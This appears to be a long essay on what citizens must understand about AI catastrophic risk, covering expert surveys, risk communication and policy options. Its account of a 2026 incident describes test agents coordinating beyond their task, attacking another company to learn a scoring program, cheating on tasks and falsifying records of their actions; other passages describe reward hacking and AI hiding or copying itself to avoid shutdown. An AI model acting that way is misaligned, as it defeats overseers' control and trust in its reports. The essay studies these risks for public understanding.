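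She applies her view to the Italian town of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in 2009. A court later convicted members of a scientific risk commission of manslaughter, though the scientists among them won their appeal. Shortly before the earthquake, one official told a television interviewer that the small tremors of recent months were a good sign because they released energy. The residents couldn't have done the seismology, but they could have asked whether this made a big earthquake impossible, and no honest expert would have said yes.

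Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, describes a halfway stage at which people can talk sensibly about a subject without being able to contribute to it. He admits that this stage is hard to reach. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied this ability, struggled to pass as a physicist in conversation. Moore also explains why philosophers' favourite example, an astronomer who predicts an eclipse, is misleading. A layperson who can't follow the calculation can still look at the sky on the right day. Policy questions seldom allow such a check, and nobody would be alive to confirm a prediction of human extinction.

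For AI, Lane's approach is better than Anderson's alone, because Anderson's advice doesn't cover disputes among experts. Its danger is that people who examine technical claims themselves often overrate how well they have done it. It is safer for citizens to ask questions than to draw technical conclusions. A voter who hears that a model is safe because it passed its tests can ask how much it would matter if the model behaved differently outside them, but she shouldn't conclude from an evening's reading that the tests are worthless.

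### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Anderson's ranking of expertise can't help a citizen decide whether to believe Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun about the risks of AI, because both belong on its top rung. The two shared computing's highest prize with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, although he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. LeCun considers the chance of an AI catastrophe to be effectively zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

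It is also unclear whether the relevant field is AI as a whole or the narrower study of its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, from graduate students to published authors, how well they knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was *scalable oversight*, or ways to supervise systems that become more capable than people. Among those who knew this idea, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

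Field infers that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. His evidence for this is weak. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed took part. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so this knowledge accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave participants short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who fears loss of control, their opinions hardly changed. His survey better supports the modest conclusion that success in AI research doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about risk. The safety researchers in his sample knew slightly less about machine learning than the other participants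 did.

Some of the necessary knowledge lies outside computing. Moore recalls that after the Chernobyl disaster, British officials who studied the effects of fallout on sheep in Cumbria overlooked what the farmers knew. Similarly, virologists know part of the answer to whether AI could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a virus. A lack of credentials can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, has no university degree. Anderson's ranking would place him among laypeople, though he has written about this danger for more than twenty years. A citizen who wants to know the arguments needs to consider his, even though he may be wrong.

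### Salaries and warnings

Anderson's test of honesty excludes many people. According to Hanania's newsletter article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which carries an advertisement from the AI company Mechanize, the company pays software engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year before bonuses. Someone earning that much has a reason to believe her work is harmless. LeCun spent years as the chief AI scientist of Meta, which would lose money if governments severely restricted AI. Safety researchers also have an interest, because fewer people would pay for their work if the danger were imaginary. A citizen who refused to listen to anyone with an interest would lose most of the people who know the newest systems well.

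A citizen can give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking kills is more believable than one who denies it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that an Anthropic safety researcher who kept his job put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

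Cynics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and this suspicion is fair for some warnings. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and others called for making the risk of extinction a priority, in a statement that committed them to nothing. Their companies went on building more capable systems. A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker also acts against his own interests, for instance by resigning or supporting a law that would bind his employer.

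Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong. He knows how companies train models, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict how a future system will behave or whether governments will intervene in time. Outsiders can't check his claim that executives express more fear in private than in public. And the most alarmed people may be the most likely to join safety teams or resign, so the number of resignations is a poor guide to what most staff think.

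Responsibility is easier for a layperson to judge. Field's sources for Yampolskiy's 99% estimate and LeCun's near-zero one are both posts on X, where nobody reviews claims before publication, so neither deserves much weight as science. But a citizen can judge how responsibly the two men's allies argue. If someone claims that people can always switch off a dangerous AI, and hears the objection that it might have copied itself elsewhere, he ought to answer the objection. If he only repeats that computers have off switches, he is arguing irresponsibly, like the man in Anderson's story about the whales.

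### What surveys of experts have found

Anderson's last step is to look for a consensus. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found none on loss of control, and surveys show how far apart researchers are. The largest come from AI Impacts, a research group that began them in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

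AI Impacts collected the answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the average was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's figures show that about a quarter gave 1% or less. A journalist could therefore accurately write that researchers put the risk at 10%, that they put it at 18%, or that nearly half put it below 10%.

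The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

Anderson tells readers to ask whether a survey's sample is representative. Only about one in ten of the people invited to the AI Impacts survey responded. If everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was negligible, the researchers who put it at 10% or more would make up less than 4% of those invited. It is very unlikely that all the nonrespondents thought this, but the survey can't rule it out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that in 2023 the group looked up demographic details of many nonrespondents to compare them with those who had responded, but such details can't show what people think about extinction. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General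 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts also thinks it heard from too few employees of the leading companies, which now publish less.

The result can change greatly depending on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the same question before the event, and their median answer was about 50%. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of any wider group.

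Anderson also asks whether the survey questions favour a particular answer. The AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers answer such questions without thinking them through. If wording changes the dates this much, it would be rash to treat a probability of extinction as a measurement.

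The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and scores them later. The median expert on its panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about the chance that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek on Insider.gr, describes these forecasts as the best available and concludes that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds are still worrying. Scoring shows who is good at predicting the next few years, but it can't show directly who is right about extinction, which may take different skills to predict.

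A citizen also has to check what the experts were estimating. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They estimated that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing much changes. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. NDTV reported the finding as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. A reader who remembered only "10%" might think these experts agreed with Hinton, though he was talking about everyone dying.

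A citizen tired of the experts' disagreement might ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 AI Impacts question. The 10% estimate matches the median answer of the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose answers ranged from 0% to 100%. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed but became less certain. Their agreement with the researchers' median adds very little evidence, because the models learn from human writing, which includes reports of such surveys.

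### What can a citizen take on trust?

Anderson's advice to suspend judgment about the size of the risk is sound, because a bus driver has no way of knowing whether Hinton's 10% is nearer the truth than LeCun's zero. But many experts who disagree about the number agree that the risk deserves concern. About three quarters of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more, and 77% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Although the people who answer surveys may not be typical of the field, the bus driver can still trust that many people who know AI well consider the danger real, and that the field has not concluded that a catastrophe is coming.

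A citizen can also rely on facts that people with opposing interests confirm. OpenAI had good reason to deny the break-in at Hugging Face, but both companies confirm that it happened. The independent research group METR then helped establish that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated. A citizen doesn't need to read the computer logs to believe this.

Citizens should be careful about relying on experts' recommendations. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is useful to know, but as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons, technical knowledge gives nobody special authority to decide which risks are worth taking.

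If the researchers eventually reach a consensus, citizens will still have to ask how it came about. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon argues that laypeople can and should do this, because agreement among experts is not certainty. A consensus that followed years of experiments would deserve more trust than one that formed after everyone who disagreed had left.

When experts disagree, the median of their estimates is enough for some decisions. A comment published with Hanania's article points out that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, a great effort to reduce it. But the median doesn't show how far the experts differ, which can also matter. Suppose ten forecasters each give a 50% chance of a flood tomorrow. In the next valley, five forecasters are sure of a flood and five are sure there won't be one. The median is 50% in both valleys,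 but in the second, five forecasters must be badly wrong, and the mayor should find out what the two groups disagree about before she decides whether to evacuate. If she had heard only the median, she wouldn't know to ask. For the same reason, someone who knows one expert's estimate of the risks of AI, or the average of many, doesn't understand those risks without also knowing how far the experts differ.

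Low estimates of risk can also mislead because, as another comment on Hanania's article observes, some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their optimism depends on restrictions and is no argument against them.

Field found that the experts he studied tended to fall into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people will be able to control, and the other expects advanced AI to be more like an agent with drives of its own. A voter who knows only that experts disagree can't tell which news should change her mind. If she also knows that the camps differ over whether people could always switch off a capable system, she can see why it matters that a model got out of its test environment, and why it also matters that people stopped it.

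## What would the understanding have to include?

An account of what citizens should understand about AI is more useful if it starts from the decisions they face and works backwards to the facts that could change those decisions. A textbook might start instead with data, neural networks and the kinds of machine learning, but someone could pass an exam on all this and still have no idea whether to support a pause in AI development.

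### Starting from the decision

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed this method, the *mental-models approach*, in the 1990s. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, hold that a message about a risk should focus on what people need to know and don't know already. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell the public, and then blame the public for missing the point. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, sets out five steps:

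1. The researchers ask people about their goals and options, and ask scientists what they know that bears on them.
2. They draw a diagram of the factors that affect the outcome, with arrows to show which factors help to predict which others.
3. They interview people about how they think the thing works.
4. They compare the interviews with the diagram, and add to the diagram if the experts have left something out.
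5. They write a message, ask people to think aloud while reading it, and revise it until readers understand it.

Homeowners can fairly easily fix a problem with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, but interviews found that people thought of it as a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste. Someone who doesn't know the problem can be fixed has little reason to test for radon, and a lesson on radioactivity might never mention that it can. Experts can also miss relevant facts, as in Kenya, where they wanted farmers to disinfect poultry carcasses but hadn't realised that customers were afraid of the disinfectant.

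In his later work, Fischhoff advises scientists to select the few facts people most need, rather than the many that would be nice to know, and not to treat a request for help as a chance to teach basic science. He had already seen companies try to choose the facts the public heard. In an interview, *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), he recalls that companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology approached him and his colleagues in the 1970s because they wanted the public to see their technologies as beneficial and safe.

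Arthur Lupia's criticism of political quizzes rests on a similar idea, that a fact is worth knowing if it helps a person do a particular task better. He studied Californians voting on five complicated insurance measures in 1988. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured, voted much like those who had studied them. This shortcut works less well for AI. A company that supports a bill to restrict AI may sincerely fear the danger, or it may hope that the rules will keep out smaller rivals. A voter needs to know something about the bill to tell which is more likely.

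At first, researchers used the mental-models approach mostly for private choices on which the science was fairly settled. Others have since extended it, and Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin discuss using it for decisions about whether to support climate policies. With AI, experts also dispute some of the arrows in the diagram, so a citizen has to know which ones.

What she needs to know also depends on the kind of decision she is making. Fischhoff and Davis (2014), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, distinguish between watching for a signal to act (as when deciding whether to flee a hurricane), choosing among fixed options (such as medical treatments), and creating options (such as rules for a new technology). Elliott's stand-by citizen watches for a signal, a voter with two candidates chooses among fixed options, and a campaigner who drafts a proposal creates one. The six items below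 are for the stand-by citizen and the voter, and each is included because learning it might change a reasonable person's decision.

### How developers make AI

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and if the program misbehaves, someone can look for the faulty line. A column in The Progressive explains that developers of advanced AI instead feed a system huge amounts of data and let it form its own internal patterns. They also reward it for good results. Because nobody writes the patterns, the developers can't fully predict what the system will do. In one well-known case, developers rewarded a system for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finishing the race.

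This affects whether the law should require tests and how much a passed test proves. A voter who thinks of AI as ordinary software will believe companies can guarantee that a system won't do certain things. When a system causes harm, she will assume somebody told it to, and she may support a law that punishes only people who give harmful instructions.

### Four routes to catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a guide for general readers, sorts the dangers into malicious use, competition, accidents in organisations, and AI that escapes control. It discusses the concentration of power mainly under malicious use. It is better for a voter to treat that separately, because measures against misuse can make it worse. If the law lets only three companies own the most dangerous systems, terrorists will find it harder to get one, but those three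 companies will be very powerful. Competition and accidents can be treated together, since companies in a hurry take fewer precautions. The four dangers to understand are then malicious use, concentration of power, competition together with accidents, and AI that escapes control.

*Misuse.* A few people want to kill as many others as they can. The cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, hoped to bring about the end of the world. Such people rarely have the skill to make a contagious disease, but an AI system that gives expert help to anyone could supply that skill.

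Citizens would have to understand how people could lose control of an AI system. Developers train these systems by rewarding results, so a system may learn to pursue a goal they didn't intend. Staying on usually helps it achieve that goal, so a capable enough system might hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere, and people might then be unable to stop it.

The understanding would have to include how AI could concentrate power. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. If AI systems could do this work, a small group that controlled them could watch everybody and crush resistance without many people's help, and might never lose power.

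*Racing and accidents.* A company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and governments worry about falling behind other countries. Each therefore takes risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. Hurried organisations also ignore their own warnings, as NASA did before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986.

A voter who doesn't know these routes may support a remedy for the wrong danger. Checking customers' identities might stop a terrorist, but it won't stop a system from escaping the company's own laboratory. Outside tests might catch that system, but they won't restrain a government that wants to use an obedient system for bad purposes.

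The four routes don't cover every serious harm from AI. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic works and found 13 categories of large-scale risk, including discrimination, pollution and harm to animals. It recorded what scholars had written without judging how plausible it was. Many of these harms matter a great deal, and anyone voting on a data center should think about pollution. But they mostly fall short of catastrophe, and those that don't tend to be versions or results of the four routes. The review also notes that such risks tend to build up gradually. A country might therefore lose its self-government over many years, and a citizen who expects a sudden disaster might not notice.

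### Speed and uncertainty

In 2023 Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed. Three years later OpenAI's systems broke into another company during a test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, will soon be as capable. A citizen needs to know that the impression of AI she formed two years ago is probably wrong, and that nobody can confidently predict how AI will change in the next two years. She doesn't need to memorise test scores, which go out of date within months.

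This matters mainly for timing. A law can take years to pass and put into effect, but a voter who judges the danger by an old chatbot that couldn't do arithmetic may think there is plenty of time.

She also needs to know what an uncertain forecast means. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them asked the others what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from one in five to four in five, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* (Fischhoff, 2012). Fischhoff also describes a 2005 survey of public health experts, most of whom put the chance that bird flu would begin to spread easily between people within three years at around 10%. It didn't, and people who thought the experts had predicted a pandemic could dismiss them as alarmists. But a 10% chance was reason enough to prepare, given how many of those infected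 might have died. Likewise, if there is no AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, that will not show that the warnings of 2026 were foolish.

### Harms that nobody could undo

A bank that finds its AI system has been refusing loans unfairly can withdraw the system and compensate the customers. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't get all the copies back if the model turns out to help terrorists. Hendrycks and his coauthors point out that a single research group might publish such a model even if every other group thought it too dangerous. Human extinction is permanent, and a dictatorship that no longer needed human soldiers might be too.

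The distinction affects whether to act before there is proof. It is sensible to let companies sell most products and fix what goes wrong, because society learns from its mistakes. But a voter who applies this rule to everything will wait for proof of a danger even when the proof might be a catastrophe, while a voter who ignores the rule may want to ban every AI system that could ever treat a customer badly.

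### Who decides, and what they could do

Citizens would need to know who has the power to act on these risks. At present the companies make most of the important decisions, including which precautions to take internally. Congress could pass binding rules, but a town council can do little except refuse permission for a data center. A citizen who doesn't know this may mistake the voluntary White House accord for a law, or lobby a mayor who can't help her.

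She also needs to know roughly what the choices are. The column in The Progressive calls for licences, outside inspections, legal liability and a halt to new computing capacity for training the largest models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recommends building teams that can respond to emergencies instead, and warns that banning whole categories of experiments could stifle progress without making anyone safer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. The table gives the main options, each with its most obvious drawback.

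| Option | What it could prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Dangers that companies choose to guard against | Nobody can enforce them when a rival gets ahead |
| Legal liability | Carelessness, if victims can sue | Comes too late for a permanent harm |
| Licences and outside tests | Dangers that tests can detect | Delay, expense and fewer small competitors |
| A pause or ban | Dangers from systems more capable than today's | Lost benefits, and rivals abroad may carry on |
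| Emergency response teams | Damage that somebody notices in time | Little use against fast or hidden harm |

A voter who has heard of only two options, a ban and doing nothing, will choose between them, though she might have preferred another.

### What delay would cost

AI could help doctors find treatments, and it already translates documents and reads text aloud for blind people. Even The Progressive, which wants a moratorium, accepts that such benefits are real. Delaying AI also harms the people it would have helped, although nobody can identify them.

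Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would delay by a year a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people annually, roughly as many as malaria does. The delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. If the pause also cut the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by 0.0075 percentage points, it would save 600,000 lives on average, cancelling out those deaths. Both inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts only deaths among people now alive. But it shows why a voter has to consider both sides. If she forgets the benefits of AI, she will think a pause does no harm and see no reason to ask how long it should last. She should also ask which systems it would cover, since a pause on the largest general models might not delay a small program that only looks for tumours.

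### What a citizen can leave out

Citizens don't need to know how to program. Programming experience might even mislead them slightly, because a person who has only written ordinary software is used to machines that follow written instructions.

A voter also doesn't need her own probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)". Fischhoff wants experts to state their probabilities in numbers because phrases like "serious possibility" are so vague, but that doesn't mean each listener has to produce a number too. If the pause described above would remove a tenth of the danger, however large the danger is, its costs and benefits would balance at a 0.075% chance of extinction. The benefits would outweigh the costs at either 2% or 20%, so a voter wouldn't need to decide between those two figures. She does have to consider whether the risk might be below 0.075%, as some experts believe, but that is a much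 easier question than whether it is 6% or 7%.

Finally, citizens don't need details that would help someone cause harm. To vote on rules about AI and biology, a person has to know that AI might enable more people to make a dangerous virus, but not which virus or how. However, companies and officials can also use secrecy to hide their mistakes. A partial solution is to let an independent person see the secret material and tell the public whether anything important is missing, as happened after the break-in at Hugging Face.

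### What to learn from the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026 OpenAI published an account of the incident, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published another. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that each work on a task independently, and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

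Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and not to look for answers, as OpenAI had first explained. By then the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

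A citizen can connect most of this to the list. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during training, which sometimes rewarded it. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused. So an AI system can do something its developers didn't want even when its own reasoning includes an objection.

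The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Voters should remember this finding because many proposals for controlling AI rely on people or programs reading such records.

The incident was also an organisational accident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, to ask as a customer whether its data were safe. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. One of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI says that its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a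 day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. That may be true, but OpenAI checked this after using hindsight to improve the system.

People draw different conclusions from these facts. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees, and adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it might be the last we get. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disagrees. She says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering and that talk of machines with intentions helps it escape blame. The Foundation for American Innovation compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet and led to the first national team for computer emergencies.

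These views are more compatible than they sound. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger gets out, the zookeeper is to blame, but the escape is dangerous because the animal is a tiger. Khlaaf is right that better precautions could have prevented this break-in. But the precautions have to work every time, at every company with a comparable system, and the next system may be harder to contain.

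OpenAI's account shows the agents getting in each other's way, so a citizen should not conclude that they acted as a single mind. The agents also did no permanent damage on the scale of a catastrophe. Banning such tests would be an odd response, since companies run them to find out what a model can do before they release it.

She should also notice who controlled the investigation. OpenAI chose which dates the outsiders could study and could remove confidential material from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important without saying so. It did not pay them, but it gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not examine how OpenAI had responded or whether its planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges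 independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigations to go further and examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. Voters can influence whether the law requires such investigations.

### Two candidates and a bill

Suppose two candidates for the Senate disagree about a bill that would require any company training a very capable AI system to get a licence, pass outside tests before releasing the system, and report serious incidents. Ruiz supports the bill and says it will make AI safe. Novak opposes it and says that companies should pay for any harm they cause, and that the government shouldn't act on speculation.

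A voter who knows only that some experts are worried will probably vote for her usual party, unless her own worry leads her to choose Ruiz. One who knows the six items can ask both candidates better questions. She might start with Ruiz's promise. Nobody can fully predict what a trained system will do, so a system that passes a test is safer to release but could still cause harm. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing inside OpenAI, with a model the company didn't intend to release, so a bill that requires tests only before release would not have prevented it. The voter could ask Ruiz whether she would extend the bill to systems that companies use internally.

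Novak's plan works well for ordinary harms. If an AI system ruins a firm's accounts, the firm can sue, and the fear of lawsuits will make developers more careful. But no court can compensate people for extinction, and a company that caused a million deaths would go bankrupt long before it could pay the damages. She could ask him how he would handle harms too large or too permanent for a lawsuit. If he proposes emergency teams, she knows that they help only if somebody notices the problem in time. She also knows that OpenAI needed a warning from Hugging Face and a further four days to discover what its own agents had done.

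She should also press Ruiz about the bill's drawbacks. Licences may delay useful systems, and if only a few rich companies can afford them, the bill could concentrate power. Ruiz might reply that the bill applies to so few companies that small ones won't be affected. The voter can check that by finding out how large a system has to be before the bill covers it.

None of this determines her vote. She might vote for Novak because she thinks the tests would achieve little and the delay would lead to deaths, or for Ruiz because she thinks strengthening a weak law is easier than passing a new one. If Ruiz refuses to cover internal systems and Novak accepts the need for compulsory incident reports, she may find that the candidates disagree less than their slogans suggest. Whichever candidate she chooses, she could say what would have changed her mind, unlike an uninformed voter.

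### Is the list too long?

Six items, one of which has four parts, may seem a lot to ask of someone who also has to think about schools, taxes and wars. Adding facts can also do harm. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Fischhoff's warning that too many badly chosen facts bore or annoy readers, and gives the leaflets in medicine boxes as an example.

These items take less time to learn than they seem to. They fit within the five to fifteen hours estimated earlier for a voter to become oriented, and much of that time would go to examples. If twenty political subjects each required ten hours, a voter would need 200 hours, or slightly less than an hour a week between presidential elections. Many people already spend more than that on the news, and they know a good deal about schools and taxes from their own lives.

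The kind of interviews Morgan and Fischhoff recommend would probably shorten the list further. If they showed that most people already know AI is developing very quickly, nobody would need to teach them that. A person with only one hour should perhaps start with the four routes, the irreversible harms, and who decides. She can look up AI's latest abilities before an election, and candidates who oppose restrictions will tell her about the disadvantages of delay.

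Shortening the list to just the dangers would be a mistake, because a voter who knew the four routes but not the options or the downsides of delay might be frightened without being any better at choosing.

### Is it too shallow?

An AI researcher might make the opposite complaint, that a person could memorise the six items in an afternoon and recite them like a child who can recite E = mc² without knowing what it means. By the first section's standard, that person would know some facts but not understand the risk.

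That is true of someone who only memorises the items. But the items explain one another, and a person who sees how can answer questions nobody has taught her. Suppose, for example, developers learned to predict and control their systems perfectly. Loss of control would largely disappear, and so would many accidents, but terrorists could still misuse a system, and a dictator would find a perfectly controllable one even more useful. Someone who works this out understands something about the risk that a person who thinks AI would then be safe has missed.

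She can explain why a system might resist being switched off, but she has to rely on experts to judge whether present training methods are likely to produce one that does, which is much of what they disagree about. Patients also manage with partial understanding. A man who takes a blood thinner may know nothing about the chemistry of clotting, but if he knows that the drug makes bleeding harder to stop, he can see for himself why he should mention it to his dentist. Fischhoff similarly thinks that people can grasp the gist of an uncertainty about the oceans without taking a course in ecology.

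A legislator won't learn from the six items which systems a bill should cover or what should count as passing a test, but she might learn enough to notice that she needs help.

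## Can the content be set without settling disputed values?

The previous section lists six items because each could change a reasonable person's decision. But which facts could change a person's decision depends on what that person cares about. Someone who most wants to protect small firms needs to know what a licence would cost them, while someone who worries about her grandchildren may care more about which disasters would be irreversible. Anyone who writes one list for both people may be presenting their own politics as general knowledge.

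*Reasonable disagreement* is disagreement about values that persists among people who reason carefully and in good faith. They can't settle it by looking something up, as they could a disagreement about the height of a mountain. If understanding the risks of AI required citizens to adopt certain disputed values, the duty to understand would amount to a duty to agree with whoever decided what citizens must understand.

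### Why the content might have to stay open

Bøyum argues that voters owe each other a political education, but that nobody can specify what it must contain. His first reason is that it is hard to set a minimum standard. In nursing, the job sets one, because a nurse has to be able to take blood safely. Philosophers set their own, since they all think their colleagues should know something about Plato and Kant. Voters can't get a standard in either way, because their different ideas of a good society lead them to disagree about what voting ought to achieve, and there is no community of experts on that question apart from the people themselves.

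They would also disagree about which subjects matter. An economist may think nobody can govern without some economics, and a lover of literature may reply that novels teach empathy, which matters more. They could agree to accept either subject, but somebody else would want hers to be compulsory. A Marxist may consider a classical economist incompetent because of what the economist thinks he knows. Some people hold that nobody understands poverty without having lived in it. Bøyum claims only that all these views are within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. He concludes that a voter must acquire whatever type and amount of knowledge she genuinely and reasonably thinks she needs.

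This is a strong argument against Bøyum's target, examinations that would take away people's votes. It relies on the principle that a society must be able to justify the way it distributes political power to every qualified point of view. But telling people that they ought to know about loss of control takes no power from them. People often make moral demands that some reasonable person rejects, such as that everyone should eat less meat, and nobody thinks they must wait for unanimity first.

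The argument also concerns political competence as a whole, and people who disagree about the full list of what voters should know may still agree on some items. The Marxist and the economist could both want voters to know which candidate supports which bill. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence and an investor in AI could both want voters to know that the White House accord is voluntary. So it is worth finding out which parts of the content depend on disputed values.

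### Where values enter

*Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* observes that groups differ vastly in what they consider risky about AI. Not all of these differences are about values. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. People on either side could care equally about human survival, so a citizen can learn what both men think without anyone choosing her values for her.

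Even if everyone agreed on the facts, other disputes would remain, including over which harms count as catastrophic and how bad they are. At a conference in Montreal in October 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that people think less about "P(doom)" and more about "P(dystopia)". According to Ethan Zuckerman, who co-chaired the conference, Marcus is particularly worried about governments that use AI surveillance to stay in power.

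Zuckerman describes a dystopia of his own. Reputable news organisations are losing advertising money and blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies, while most misinformation sites let those programs in. AI systems therefore draw on worse sources. In one audit, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice about Quebec came from an amateur's error-filled website. Zuckerman fears that the few companies controlling what people read will cooperate with whoever controls the government. He adds that people who worry about extinction often cite the trillions of future humans it would prevent, but that a government able to manipulate public debate for generations could deprive those same trillions of freedom.

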